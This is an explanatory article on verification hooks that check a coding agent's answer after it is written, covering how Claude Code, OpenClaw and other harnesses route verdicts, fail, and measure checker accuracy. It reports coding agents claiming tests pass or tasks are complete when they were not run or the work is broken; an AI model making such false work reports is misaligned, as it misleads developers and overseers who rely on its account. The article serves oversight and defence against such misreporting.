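# Checking an AI agent's answer after it is written and deciding what the user sees

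## What a verification hook is and what it can do with an answer

A verification hook is an automatic check on an AI agent's answer. The software that runs the agent starts the check after the agent writes its answer, and the software's designer decides what happens next. The user may get the answer unchanged, with a warning, rewritten, or not at all. The best-documented cases are in coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer.

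### The loop, the harness and the hook

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop and lets it use tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text (the prompt) to the model.
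2. The model produces either a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user.
3. After a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and goes back to step 2.
4. After a message for the user, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

A turn is one pass through these steps, from request to message, and can contain hundreds of tool calls. The draft is the closing message before any changes prompted by a check. In a coding agent, the main product is often the code, which the agent has already written to disk by the time the draft appears. The draft is then mostly an account of that work, and a check can examine the account, the work, or whether the two agree.

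The harness is the software around the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include deciding what text the model gets, when validation runs and when the agent may stop. The word also causes some confusion because an evaluation harness is software that scores a model's work afterwards, usually on a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the two by timing, since an agent harness acts during the task. A verification hook is part of the agent harness, so it can still affect what the user gets.

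A hook is a program or model call that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in the loop, such as just before a tool call or at the end of a turn. Many hooks do things other than verification. For example, Nous Research's *Event Hooks*, written for a different agent, includes one that sends the developer a phone message when a task reaches ten steps. A verification hook sends the draft to a checker, which may be a script, a test suite, the same model again, another model, or a second agent with its own tools. The checker returns a verdict of pass, error found, or no usable result, which can happen when a test suite fails to start. The action is what the harness then does with the draft.

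### A forced check and a requested one

A developer who wants the tests run can do something simpler than writing a hook and add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to run the tests before reporting that it is done. The model will often follow this instruction, but it is only text in the prompt, so nothing stops the agent from finishing without a test run. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, presents hooks as the solution to this problem because the harness runs them without relying on the model to do so.

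*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted the runs in which a coding agent marked its work as verified without a relevant check after its last change to the code. With a reminder to check, such claims fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs during the initial phase, but over complete runs, which include work after the agent resumed, they rose from 22 to 32. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because both are secondary analyses without correction for multiple tests, the rise could easily be chance (p = 0.156), and an AI assistant did the labelling. Still, a designer could not rely on that reminder. In a small experiment with one run per condition, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) found that four agents resolved a conflict between two written rules in different ways, while a gate outside the model blocked every forbidden request that reached it.

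The harness ensures only that the check runs every time. In Claude Code, the hook can put its question to a language model or to a second agent that reads files and runs commands. The verdict can still be wrong, because it is a model's judgement.

### One false report and seven ways to handle it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates. The agent edits the function and answers, "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass," but it never ran the tests. At the end of the turn, a hook starts a script that searches the record of the agent's commands for a test run. The script finds none, then runs the project's 42 tests itself, and 1 fails. The verdict is "error found", with the missing test run and the failing test as the reasons.

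Those reasons describe two separate faults. The agent had no basis for its claim, and the claim is also false. If all 42 tests had passed, the claim would have been true but still baseless, and a checker that only ran the tests would have accepted the draft. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines claims that the evidence contradicts separately from claims that go further than the records can support, and counts both as unfaithful. A designer has to decide early whether a true but unsupported claim counts as an error, because every later count of missed errors depends on that decision.

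Reports like the date-parser one are common. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 disputed claims, chosen because a user had objected and the agent had then backed down, 69.3% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database's setup, but the code it added discarded every database command it should have run, because each block of commands began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

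*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, shows the same bias towards reporting success, on a smaller scale. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

The table gives the full text that the developer in the running example would read under each action.

| Action | What the user reads |
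|---|---|
| Show unchanged | "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass." |
| Append a verdict | "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass." Below it: "Automatic check: error found. The agent did not run the tests. 1 of 42 fails." |
| Revise silently | "I changed the date parser. 41 of 42 tests pass and 1 still fails." |
| Revise and disclose | "I changed the date parser. 41 of 42 tests pass and 1 still fails. Correction after an automatic check: my first version said that all tests pass, but I had not run them." |
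| Withhold | "An automatic check found an error in the agent's answer, so we are not showing it. The agent's changes to your files are still in place." |
| Substitute another model's answer | "I rewrote the date parser and ran the tests. All 42 pass." |
| Escalate to a person | "An automatic check found a problem with this answer. A reviewer is looking at it and will reply to you." |

The silent revision in the table corrects only the report. The agent could instead repair the code until all 42 tests pass, and its new message might then be "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass", the same sentence as in the first row. The sentence would now be true, unlike in the first row, but the developer would have no way to tell.

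Withholding a coding agent's answer removes the description of its work but leaves the work in place. The developer now has an altered date parser and no description of the change, which is why the notice in the table has a second sentence. Substituting a second model's answer introduces a new claim about the tests, which is also unchecked unless the hook runs again on that answer.

### Where the actions came from

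Methods for revising answers developed separately from methods for withholding them. In late 2022, Anthropic prompted language models to criticise their own output to produce training data. By 2023, researchers were also using such criticism to improve the answer to the current task. In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, repeating if needed. In Reflexion, an agent describes the lessons of a failed attempt in words and keeps them for the next attempt, which, as Yang and colleagues note, requires no change to the model's weights. CRITIC, a related method, uses outside tools to find faults. This work aimed to improve the final answer and, because benchmarks have no users, rarely considered whether to tell a user about discarded ones.

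Guardrail libraries, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, appeared around the same time. A developer places the library between a model and its users, and it runs each output through rules or classifiers before anyone sees it. The library can block an output that fails or replace it with a stock reply. These libraries usually targeted unsafe or off-topic text more than false reports of work.

Lifecycle hooks bring both abilities to the harness of a coding agent. A hook at the end of the agent's turn can send the agent back to work, much as the self-critique methods did. Anthropic's change log for Claude Code shows that this hook existed by 3 July 2025, when the company split it into one event for the main agent and one for its helpers. A second kind of hook, which Scripps AI Enablement's *Hooks* dates to 27 May 2026, is closer to a filter, because it can alter or hide the agent's text as it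 appears on the screen. With both hooks in one product, the designer can choose who learns what the checker found, a choice that designers of self-critique methods and filters did not have to think about much.

### Who gets the verdict

The actions differ mainly in whether they send the verdict to the model, to the user or to a log. According to Anthropic's technical reference for Claude Code, some fields of a hook's output pass text to the model, another shows a message to the user, and most plain output goes to a debug log.

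If the verdict goes only to the log, the developer in the example reads the first row of the table and doesn't learn of the verdict. If the verdict goes to the user and the draft stays unchanged, the result is an appended verdict. If it goes to the model but not the user, the agent can revise silently. Disclosed revision requires sending the verdict to both the model and the user. When an answer is withheld or escalated, the user usually learns only that something was wrong, while the reasons go to the log or the reviewer.

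The model is the reader designers can most easily forget. Bolin explains that the harness puts earlier messages back into the prompt at every new turn. Suppose the developer sees the appended verdict and asks, "Which test fails?" If the verdict went only to her screen, the model's prompt still contains the statement that all tests pass and nothing about a failure. The display hook in Claude Code can cause the same mismatch. It changes the text on the screen, but the model and the saved transcript keep the original, so after a correction the user and the model have different versions of the message.

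The user can also be another agent. Yang and colleagues point out that when work runs over several sessions, an agent that starts afresh depends on the records of earlier ones. If those records contain a false "all tests pass", the agent will take it as fact and may have no reason to run the tests again. It will not see a verdict that appears only as a coloured banner on somebody's screen.

The log matters most when the user does not have the verdict, whether or not the model does. After a silent revision, only the log keeps the draft and the reasons for changing it.

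### Two aims that can pull apart

People add verification hooks so that fewer wrong answers reach users and so that users know how far to trust the answers they see. Developers use that knowledge when they read an agent's reports to decide which changes to accept and which to look into.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows that the aims can favor different methods. Suppose 37 of 100 work reports contain an unfaithful claim, about the rate that Yang and colleagues found. Suppose also that the checker catches 20 of the 37 and raises no false alarms, and that every revision succeeds. Silent revision leaves 17 bad reports, while appended verdicts leave all 37, with a warning on 20 of them. Silent revision is clearly better on the first aim. But 17 bad reports reach the user without a warning under both methods, and the user learns about a particular report, or about how often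 this agent gets things wrong, only from appended verdicts.

That does not make the appended verdict better. A developer who wanted a working date parser may not need to know that an earlier version failed a test, and a warning leaves her with the repair still to do. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with an unfaithful claim took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, and 40.28% of the users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, against 17.90% in a comparison sample. These figures cover only cases in which the user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. When nobody notices, there is no conversation to measure, and whoever next relies on the date parser faces the consequences.

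## Where the check runs and what it can still change

When a coding agent finishes its turn, its answer is usually already on the developer's screen. A check that starts then can add a verdict or make the agent write another answer, but it cannot take back what the developer has read. A check that starts earlier can change the text, but has less of it to judge.

### From the first line to the end of the turn

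Most harnesses stream an answer, which means they display it while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives enough detail to follow one answer through Claude Code. The answer used here is the report from the running example, "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass."

1. The model writes the message. Whenever a batch of whole lines is ready, Claude Code runs any MessageDisplay hook on those lines and then puts them on the screen.
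2. The last batch carries a field, `final`, with the value true. The whole message is now on the screen.
3. If the message contains no request for a tool, the agent has finished responding. Claude Code runs the Stop hook and passes it the message in a field named `last_assistant_message`.
4. If the Stop hook doesn't object, the turn ends.

The developer has the full draft in front of her before the Stop hook starts. Anthropic doesn't state this directly, but it follows from the order of the two events. Whether she reads the draft before the check finishes depends on how long the check takes. A script that searches a log may finish before she reaches the end of the sentence, while a four-minute test suite gives her time to read the claim, believe it and merge the code.

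A Stop hook therefore also cannot produce a silent revision in an ordinary terminal session. If the hook sends the agent back to work, the first report stays above the second, with a notice from the hook in between. This is a rough kind of disclosed revision, since the developer has both versions but may not get an explanation of what changed.

A program built on the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for running the same agent inside other software, receives the agent's messages and can wait for the Stop hook before it shows them to anyone. MessageDisplay works differently in the SDK, where it runs once per message on the complete text. Anthropic lists that event for the TypeScript version of the library but not the Python version.

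Some turns end without a check. The Stop hook does not run if the user interrupts the agent. An error from the model's server triggers a different event, StopFailure, which cannot send the agent back to work. Anthropic warns that hooks in the SDK may also not fire when the agent reaches its turn limit, which is a problem because an agent that runs out of turns has probably left work unfinished.

### Sending the agent back to work

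A Stop hook that finds an error can return the decision "block" with a reason. This prevents the agent from stopping, but the answer still appears. Claude Code gives the reason to the model as its next instruction, and the turn continues. In the running example, the model would read that it never ran the tests and that 1 of 42 fails. It could then repair the function or just correct its report.

A Stop hook that always blocks would keep the agent working forever, so Claude Code has two safeguards. The hook's input includes a field, `stop_hook_active`, which is true when the agent is already continuing because of a Stop hook. A cautious script lets the agent stop when the field is true, so it blocks only once. Claude Code also caps consecutive continuations at eight. It overrides the next block and ends the turn, so the ninth draft becomes the final answer even though it failed the check.

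The cap stops an agent that only argues about the failing test, but the count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that edits a file and reruns the tests in every round therefore never reaches the cap, and it can keep spending money on a test it cannot fix. A designer who wants at most three attempts can enforce that limit by counting them in the script, for example in a file named after `prompt_id`, the identifier Claude Code gives each user prompt.

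A checker that is a single model call can end the loop by answering that the condition is impossible to meet, and Claude Code then lets the turn end. An agent checker doesn't have this option.

The hook's verdict can also be wrong because its input is incomplete. Claude Code writes the transcript file with a delay, so the file may lack the most recent messages when the Stop hook fires. If the script in the running example searches the transcript for a test run, it could miss tests that the agent ran a moment earlier and raise a false alarm.

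It is safer for the harness to keep a separate list of commands, using hooks that run after each tool call. The list needs both PostToolUse, which fires when a call succeeds, and PostToolUseFailure, which fires when a call fails. Anthropic's example of a failed call is a test command, so a list built from PostToolUse alone would omit failing test runs, which matter most here.

The input also lists tasks still running in the background. If the test suite is among them and the agent has reported that all tests pass, a script can detect the premature claim without waiting for the tests to finish.

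### Text for the developer and text for the model

A Stop hook can return text in four main ways, with different readers and different effects on the turn.

| What the hook returns | Who gets the text | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| `decision: "block"` with a `reason` | The model; the transcript marks it as a hook error | Continues |
| `additionalContext` | The model; the transcript marks it as hook feedback | Continues |
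| `systemMessage` | The user | Stops |
| `continue: false` with a `stopReason` | The user, and the model if the conversation goes on | Stops |

`systemMessage` is the obvious field for an appended verdict, but Anthropic notes that the model doesn't receive it, which leads to the mismatch described earlier. Adding the verdict as `additionalContext` at the Stop event doesn't solve this, because the agent then continues and writes another answer.

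There are two ways around the problem. A hook can return the verdict as a `stopReason`, which Claude Code shows to the user and keeps in the conversation. Or the Stop script can save the verdict in a file, and a second hook can add it to the model's input when the developer sends her next prompt. The second design needs more code, but it lets the Stop hook end the turn normally.

Claude Code caps `systemMessage` and `additionalContext` at 10,000 characters each. It saves anything longer to a file and passes on only the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. It does not ask the model to open the file, so a long test log should start with the failing test. Anthropic recommends writing text for the model as plain statements of fact, because text that looks like a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection. For example, a check should report "1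 of 42 tests fails" rather than give an order in capital letters.

Sometimes an agent's answer goes to another agent. Claude Code's main agent can give work to a helper, and the SubagentStop event fires when the helper finishes. A block there makes the helper continue, much as it does for the main agent. However, since version 2.1.271 some helpers deliver their report through a tool called SubagentHandback before they stop. For them, `last_assistant_message` holds only a closing remark, so a check at SubagentStop examines the wrong text, and the main agent already has the report by then. The check has to run before the SubagentHandback call, where the hook receives the full report and can still stop or rewrite it. The hook can therefore change the report without the main agent knowing.

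### Changing lines as they reach the screen

The MessageDisplay hook runs early enough to change what the developer reads. It receives newly completed lines and can return replacement text. Anthropic suggests it for tasks like hiding passwords or removing formatting, which it does well because a script can check each line separately.

Checking a report is harder, partly because it arrives in batches. "I fixed the date parser" might be on the screen before the hook receives the claim about the tests. The event also fires for the agent's remarks between tool calls. The `final` field marks the end of a message, not the end of the turn, and no other field identifies the closing answer. The hook cannot use Claude Code's built-in model or agent checkers. Its script can call a model itself, but the script has ten seconds to finish by default.

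Even after a successful replacement, the model still has the original text. This is a serious problem when the replacement corrects an error, because the model's next steps will be based on the false version. It hardly matters when the replacement hides a password, since the model doesn't need to know that the screen omits it. The developer can also see the original in Claude Code's verbose mode. If the hook changed "all tests pass" to "41 of 42 tests pass", she could switch modes and find that the two versions disagree.

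A MessageDisplay hook could collect the streamed lines and display nothing until the last batch, then check and show the whole message. But when the hook fails, Claude Code shows the original text of the current batch. If the final call timed out, the developer would see only the end of the message.

### Holding the text back

Checking an answer before it reaches the user is simpler if the harness has a step for sending it. OpenClaw, an agent that people use through chat channels, has such a step. Its *Message and delivery hooks* describes a hook, `message_sending`, that can rewrite the outgoing text or cancel the message. The hook could correct the date-parser report or withhold it before the user reads any of it. A cancellation can include a reason, and OpenClaw's newer interfaces report the cancellation to the software as a suppressed delivery, but the user gets no explanation unless the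 designer sends one.

Several checks on this hook can undo each other's changes, because every `message_sending` handler receives the original text and only the last rewrite is used. Suppose one handler corrects the claim about the tests and a later one removes a password. The message then goes out without the password but with the original claim that "all tests pass". A related hook, `reply_payload_sending`, avoids this by giving each handler the text that the previous one produced.

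When a reply is spoken, OpenClaw may pass the hook a hidden transcript of the audio, and rewriting that transcript doesn't change what the user hears. Designers should also test which version the agent's own history keeps after a rewrite, because a corrected message doesn't help the agent if its history still contains the old one.

The March 2025 release of OpenAI's Agents SDK leaves more of the decision to the developer. Its output guardrails are functions that receive an agent's final output and can raise an error. They don't rewrite the answer or make the agent try again. The developer's code catches the error and determines what to show. It can withhold the answer only if it hasn't already streamed the text to the user.

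Holding text back until it is checked makes the user wait. Suppose the model takes 10 seconds to write its report and the tests then take 40. With streaming, the developer sees the first words after about a second and the test results after 50. If the harness holds the report, she sees nothing for 50 seconds. The checked answer is ready at the same time either way, but streaming leaves her with an unchecked claim for up to 49 seconds.

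Revision lengthens the wait. If the check fails and the repair takes two minutes, a held answer appears after 210 seconds, including the time the harness takes to rerun the tests. That may be fine after a half-hour coding task, when the developer is probably doing something else, but it would be very irritating in reply to a short question.

Claude Code's MessageDisplay hook spreads the delay across the message, because the harness holds each batch of lines until the hook returns. A fast script is barely noticeable, but one that hangs can hold up a batch for up to ten seconds.

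Status text is also an easy way to make streaming safer. A hook can set its own, which Claude Code shows while the hook runs. With a message such as "Checking this report against the tests", the developer would know that the answer above is still provisional. The false claim remains, but she has a reason to wait before merging anything.

### When the check itself breaks

A checker can crash, hang or return something the harness cannot read. When this happens, a system that fails open lets the answer through, and one that fails closed holds it back. Suppose 37% of reports contain a false or unsupported claim, and the checker breaks at random on 20 of 1,000 reports. Failing open lets about 7 bad reports through unchecked, while failing closed holds back about 13 good ones.

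The table lists the defaults for the main hooks, including Claude Code's PreToolUse hook, which runs before a tool call. The times are upper limits, and most checks will finish well within them.

| Hook | What it can change | Default time limit | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, PreToolUse | Whether a tool runs, and with what input | 10 minutes for a script | The call usually proceeds to the normal permission rules |
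| Claude Code, MessageDisplay | The lines on the screen | 10 seconds | The original lines appear |
| Claude Code, Stop | Whether the agent continues | 10 minutes for a script, 60 seconds for an agent, 30 seconds for a single model call | The broken check has no effect, and the agent can stop |
| OpenClaw, `message_sending` | The outgoing text, or whether it goes out | 15 seconds | OpenClaw skips that handler |

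For many events in Claude Code, a designer can set `onFailure` to "block" so that a hook failure blocks the action, which it doesn't do by default. The setting has no effect on Stop hooks. Anthropic explains that a block at this event sends the agent back to work, and the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. Blocking on a hook failure would therefore make the agent continue because of a fault unrelated to its answer, without withholding anything.

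The same rule applies to Stop hooks in the SDK, so a hook that exceeds its time limit counts as having made no decision. The first timeout in a session produces a warning for the surrounding program, but Anthropic notes that later timeouts don't repeat the warning while the program remains unresponsive.

OpenClaw makes a similar distinction between actions and answers. By default, it blocks a tool call if a hook that runs before the call fails, but it skips a failed hook that runs before a message. A slow check may finish after the message has gone, because OpenClaw doesn't stop a handler that times out. Nous Research's agent logs hook errors and carries on, although an error in a script that runs before a tool call can block the call. Docker's agent software seems stricter, since it lists "block" for the hook that runs after an agent completes and "warn" for hooks that transform a tool's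 input or response.

A Stop hook can also detect an error and still let the answer stand. Most programs return an exit code of 1 when they fail, but Claude Code treats only exit code 2 as a block. If a designer registers a test command directly as the hook, failing tests may return 1 and the agent stops anyway. The hook needs a short script that changes the failure code to 2.

A Stop script that exits with code 2 normally blocks the agent from stopping, but Claude Code ignores the block if the script prints nothing to standard output and writes a missing-file message to standard error. It treats the hook itself as broken. A real test failure could therefore be ignored if the test fails with that message because the agent deleted a data file.

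The more reliable method is to return 0 and print the decision in JSON, a structured text format. The output must contain nothing else. If the computer's startup script prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the whole output as ordinary text and misses the decision.

A designer can reduce these risks by putting the checker inside a small wrapper script. The wrapper stops the checker shortly before Claude Code's own time limit and reports "the check could not run" to the developer through `systemMessage`. This doesn't block the draft, but it keeps her from mistaking a missing verdict for a pass. A program that holds answers back can release only those for which the hook has recorded a pass, so an answer stays hidden if the hook crashes, however the harness handles the crash.

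Running the check in the background avoids the wait but loses most of the control. Claude Code does not wait for a hook with the `async` setting, so the hook cannot block anything. The hook's messages, including the text in `systemMessage`, go to the model on the next turn and are not shown to the user. If the developer reads "all tests pass" and closes the session, she never learns the result of the check. The `asyncRewake` setting wakes the agent immediately when a background script exits with code 2. The developer may then see a second message minutes after the first, but she still depends on the model to tell her what the check found.

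### Actions that a late check cannot undo

All of these hooks check an answer after it is written, and by then the agent has usually taken other actions. It may have edited files, changed a database or sent a request to another company's server. A Stop hook can make the agent attempt a repair, which works well for a file under version control but badly for an email that has already been sent. If the agent in the running example had also released the faulty date parser to customers, the check could lead to an accurate report and a second release, but the customers would already have had the wrong dates.

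Checking right after each tool call shortens the delay, but the check still runs too late to prevent the call's effects. A PostToolUse hook can replace the tool's output before the model reads it, but Anthropic warns that any files written, commands run or network requests sent have already taken effect. Replacing the output can also remove an error message that the model needed.

A check can prevent an action only if it runs before the action. Claude Code's PreToolUse hook receives the proposed command and can block it, change it or prompt the user. A designer could use it to block any release command unless the command history shows a passing test run since the last edit. The final report would still need its own check, because an agent can misdescribe a permitted action.

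Checks before actions have gaps too. A hook set to run only on file-editing tools doesn't run when the agent changes a file with a shell command. Claude Code can also limit a hook to certain shell commands, such as those that start with `git push`, but Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules. The permission system applies whether or not a hook runs, so it is the better place to forbid irreversible actions.

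## Choosing a checker and measuring its errors

The errors a checker can find depend mostly on the information it is given. Even with good information, a checker passes some wrong drafts, so the designer also needs to know how often its verdicts are right.

### What each kind of checker can establish

The table applies the main kinds of checker to the report from the running example, "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass."

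| Checker | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Script that searches the command record | Whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit | Whether the parser works |
| Script that runs the tests | Whether the 42 tests pass now | Whether the tests cover the fault the developer reported |
| One model call that sees only the report | Whether the report is clear and consistent | Whether any of it is true |
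| The same model with fresh context, the code changes and the command record | Whether the report matches the record, and some faults in the code | Faults that this model doesn't recognise |
| A different model with the same material | The same, plus some faults that the first model doesn't recognise | Faults that neither model recognises |
| An agent that can open files and run commands | How the parser handles dates that no existing test covers | Anything it doesn't try |
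| A lookup against sources | Whether the documentation gives the date format that the agent used | Whether the code handles that format correctly |

The checker that sees only the report is cheap and fast, but nearly useless here. Suppose two agents write identical reports saying they ran the tests, but only one did. The checker gets the same input for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves a general version of this for a checker that sees a proposed tool call but not the conversation before it. The best such checker has a higher average squared error than the best checker with the full history. The difference is the variance in the probability that the tool call is allowed, taken across histories that lead to the same call and then averaged.

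In the running example, suppose 63 of 100 identical reports are true and the command record would show which ones. A checker that sees only the text, however strong its model, can do no better than give every report a 63% chance of being true. Its average squared error is then 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for a checker that always answers 50%.

In a real example from *AgentSWE*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A reader couldn't detect this from the wording of the report, but a script could by comparing the delivered file with the versions that ran.

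Scripts also miss errors, because a script tests only the condition that its author wrote into it. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a developer wanted the same database indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests comparing the indexes passed and the agent said all tasks were complete, but for some tables the code returned before the step that ensured the indexes. In another case, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and said it was done, but it had pushed to the wrong place and the developer's pull request still pointed to a different branch.

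Tests that an agent writes are even weaker evidence. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, warn that a generated test can pass because it leaves out the meaningful check or asserts something that is always true. A test with a wrong expectation can also lead the agent to "repair" working code, as *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out. A hook should therefore run the project's existing tests where it can and record whether the agent edited them.

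Scripts also raise false alarms. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examined programs that compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the reference answer. In one category of 15,704 answers that were equivalent to the reference, one program rejected 50.0% and another 4.4%. The script in the running example could also raise a false alarm if it searches the record for `pytest` and the agent started the tests with `make test`.

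An agent checker can avoid some of these problems because it can read the project and work out how to run its tests, but it still has to choose the right checks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent went through the documentation, the code and some executable checks, and reported that 10 of 10 items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column was missing.

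A lookup is useful when the draft makes a claim about a document, such as "the specification requires the year first". Software can confirm that the specification exists and contains a quoted sentence. But a model or a person usually has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, and that judgement can be wrong.

### Five rates that describe a checker

To measure a checker, someone has to find out independently which drafts are right and compare that with the verdicts. A wrong draft is either detected or missed, and a correct draft either passes or sets off a false alarm. (The checker may also return no usable result, which needs its own count.) Five rates follow from these counts:

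- Detection rate = wrong drafts in which the checker finds an error ÷ all wrong drafts
- False-alarm rate = correct drafts in which the checker reports an error ÷ all correct drafts
- Precision of an error signal = wrong drafts in which the checker finds an error ÷ all drafts in which it reports one
- Reliability of a pass = correct drafts that pass ÷ all drafts that pass
- Repair rate = detected wrong drafts that end up correct ÷ all detected wrong drafts

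The repair rate belongs to the checker and the agent together, because a vague verdict can make a good agent fail.

The detection and false-alarm rates describe what the checker does with each kind of draft. Precision and pass reliability are what a reader of a verdict needs, and they also depend on base accuracy, the share of drafts that are correct before any check. Write *a* for base accuracy, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. If every verdict is usable, then:

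- Precision = (1 − a)d ÷ [(1 − a)d + af]
- Pass reliability = a(1 − f) ÷ [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

The next table pairs one hypothetical checker with three agents of different quality. The checker flags 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of correct ones.

| Base accuracy | Precision of an error signal | Reliability of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 49% |
| 63% | 78% | 79% |
| 90% | 40% | 95% |

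An alarm is almost certainly right with the weakest agent, though a pass means very little, while most alarms are false with the strongest agent. If a designer upgrades the agent and keeps the same checker, users may therefore start to ignore its warnings. Because precision depends on the agent, a precision figure from another product is a poor guide to how the checker will do in this one.

Precision is the easiest rate to measure because a reviewer only has to look at the drafts the checker flagged. To measure detection, a reviewer also has to find the errors in drafts that passed, which is slow and easy to skip. A team that reviews only flagged drafts can report high precision for a checker that misses most errors.

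If the hook shows or passes on the checker's reasons, their accuracy needs a separate measurement. Gao (2026) reports in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* that in one test all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope. A correct "error found" verdict with the wrong explanation could send the agent to the wrong file.

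### Ten agents checking their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurement of these rates for agents with tools. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each model tried every task three times, which gave 2,669 usable records. The harness did not tell the agents to check their work.

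The difficulty was to find out whether the work was right at the moment when the agent checked it, as the benchmark grades only the final result. The researchers solved this in four steps:

1. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the exact tool call after which the agent first had a complete solution, meaning one it could have submitted for grading. They also labelled what the agent's next checks showed. They did not see the grade.
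2. A label stood if at least two of the three models agreed on it exactly. Otherwise the researchers used the labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had been the most accurate in a small trial.
3. They started a fresh copy of the task's environment and replayed the agent's commands up to the marked tool call.
4. They ran the benchmark's own grader on the result.

In one run, an agent had to complete a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a proof, ran the proof checker, read the error message, changed the faulty step and ran the checker again. The replay showed that the first proof was wrong, so the run counts as a detected error and a successful repair.

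| Measure | Average | Range across the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempted a check | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Detection rate | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct solutions that passed | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Precision of an error signal | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Reliability of a pass | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair rate | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents almost always checked, and when they reported an error, the solution was nearly always wrong. But they missed almost four in ten wrong solutions, and only about half of the solutions they passed were correct. The false-alarm rate was at most 9.75%, because 9.75% of correct solutions did not pass.

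A pass is unreliable largely because the tasks are hard. Only 31.93% of first solutions were correct, and with the average rates, the formula above gives a pass reliability of about 52%, close to the measured figure. If 63% of first solutions were correct, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 80%, but those rates might change. The four agents with the most accurate first solutions had the four lowest detection rates, perhaps because a strong agent's remaining errors are harder to find.

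The labels also affect how to read these numbers. Narrow checks counted as passes, even those that only confirmed that a file existed, so a project's full test suite could do much better than 51.52%. An error counted as detected if it was visible in a command's output, even if the agent overlooked it, so the agent's own detection rate may have been lower than 61.43%. The study used only the first round of checks after the first complete solution. The labels are imperfect, since the three models got between 76.67% and 86.67% right on 20 records that people had reviewed. One of these models, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents studied, although it could not decide a label alone.

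Even with these weaknesses, the work after the first solution raised average accuracy from 31.93% to 57.34%. Multiplying out the rates for each agent suggests that repairs of errors found in the first round account for roughly 18 or 19 points of the 25-point gain, so the agents probably also corrected errors that their first checks had missed.

A hook that only tells the agent to check its work adds little if the agent already does so, as the 99.53% figure suggests. But that figure covers only the first complete solution, and agents often keep editing. The unsupported claims that *Knowing When to Stop* counted were about work that the agent had changed since its last relevant check. A hook at the end of the turn can ensure that the check covers the final files, and it can run a better check than the agent would have chosen.

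Training can improve the agent's own checks. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write a first solution and a stronger one test and repair it. They kept the successful runs and trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's part. Three models in the Qwen3.5 family gained 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 points on TerminalBench 2.1. Training on runs done entirely by the stronger model produced smaller gains. It also cut the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by 25.87 points, compared with 2.20 points under the new method. The trained models also wrote better first solutions, so part of the gain came before any checking.

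### Binding scripts and model judges

An agent that checks its own work can ignore the result. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a harness that prevents this by using ordinary code to enforce the verdicts of two kinds of checker, called gates and judges. A gate is a fixed script, and a judge is a model that answers one question about the work. Gates run first because they use almost no compute, and judges check only work that has passed the gates. After a set number of rejections, the system declines to answer and gives the reason.

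Their pilot used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five questions whose answers require four linked facts. Neither a plain agent nor one that planned first answered any of the questions in ten runs. Both kept searching until something outside the agent stopped them. A version with gates answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. The second pass over the five questions reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct runs represent only four correctly answered questions out of five.

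Even that result may not be due to the gates, because the successful version also had what Afoud and Wu call guards, which manage the loop without judging the work. One guard blocked repeats of an identical search, and this alone might have stopped the endless searching. Afoud and Wu acknowledge the problem and plan to test gates and guards separately.

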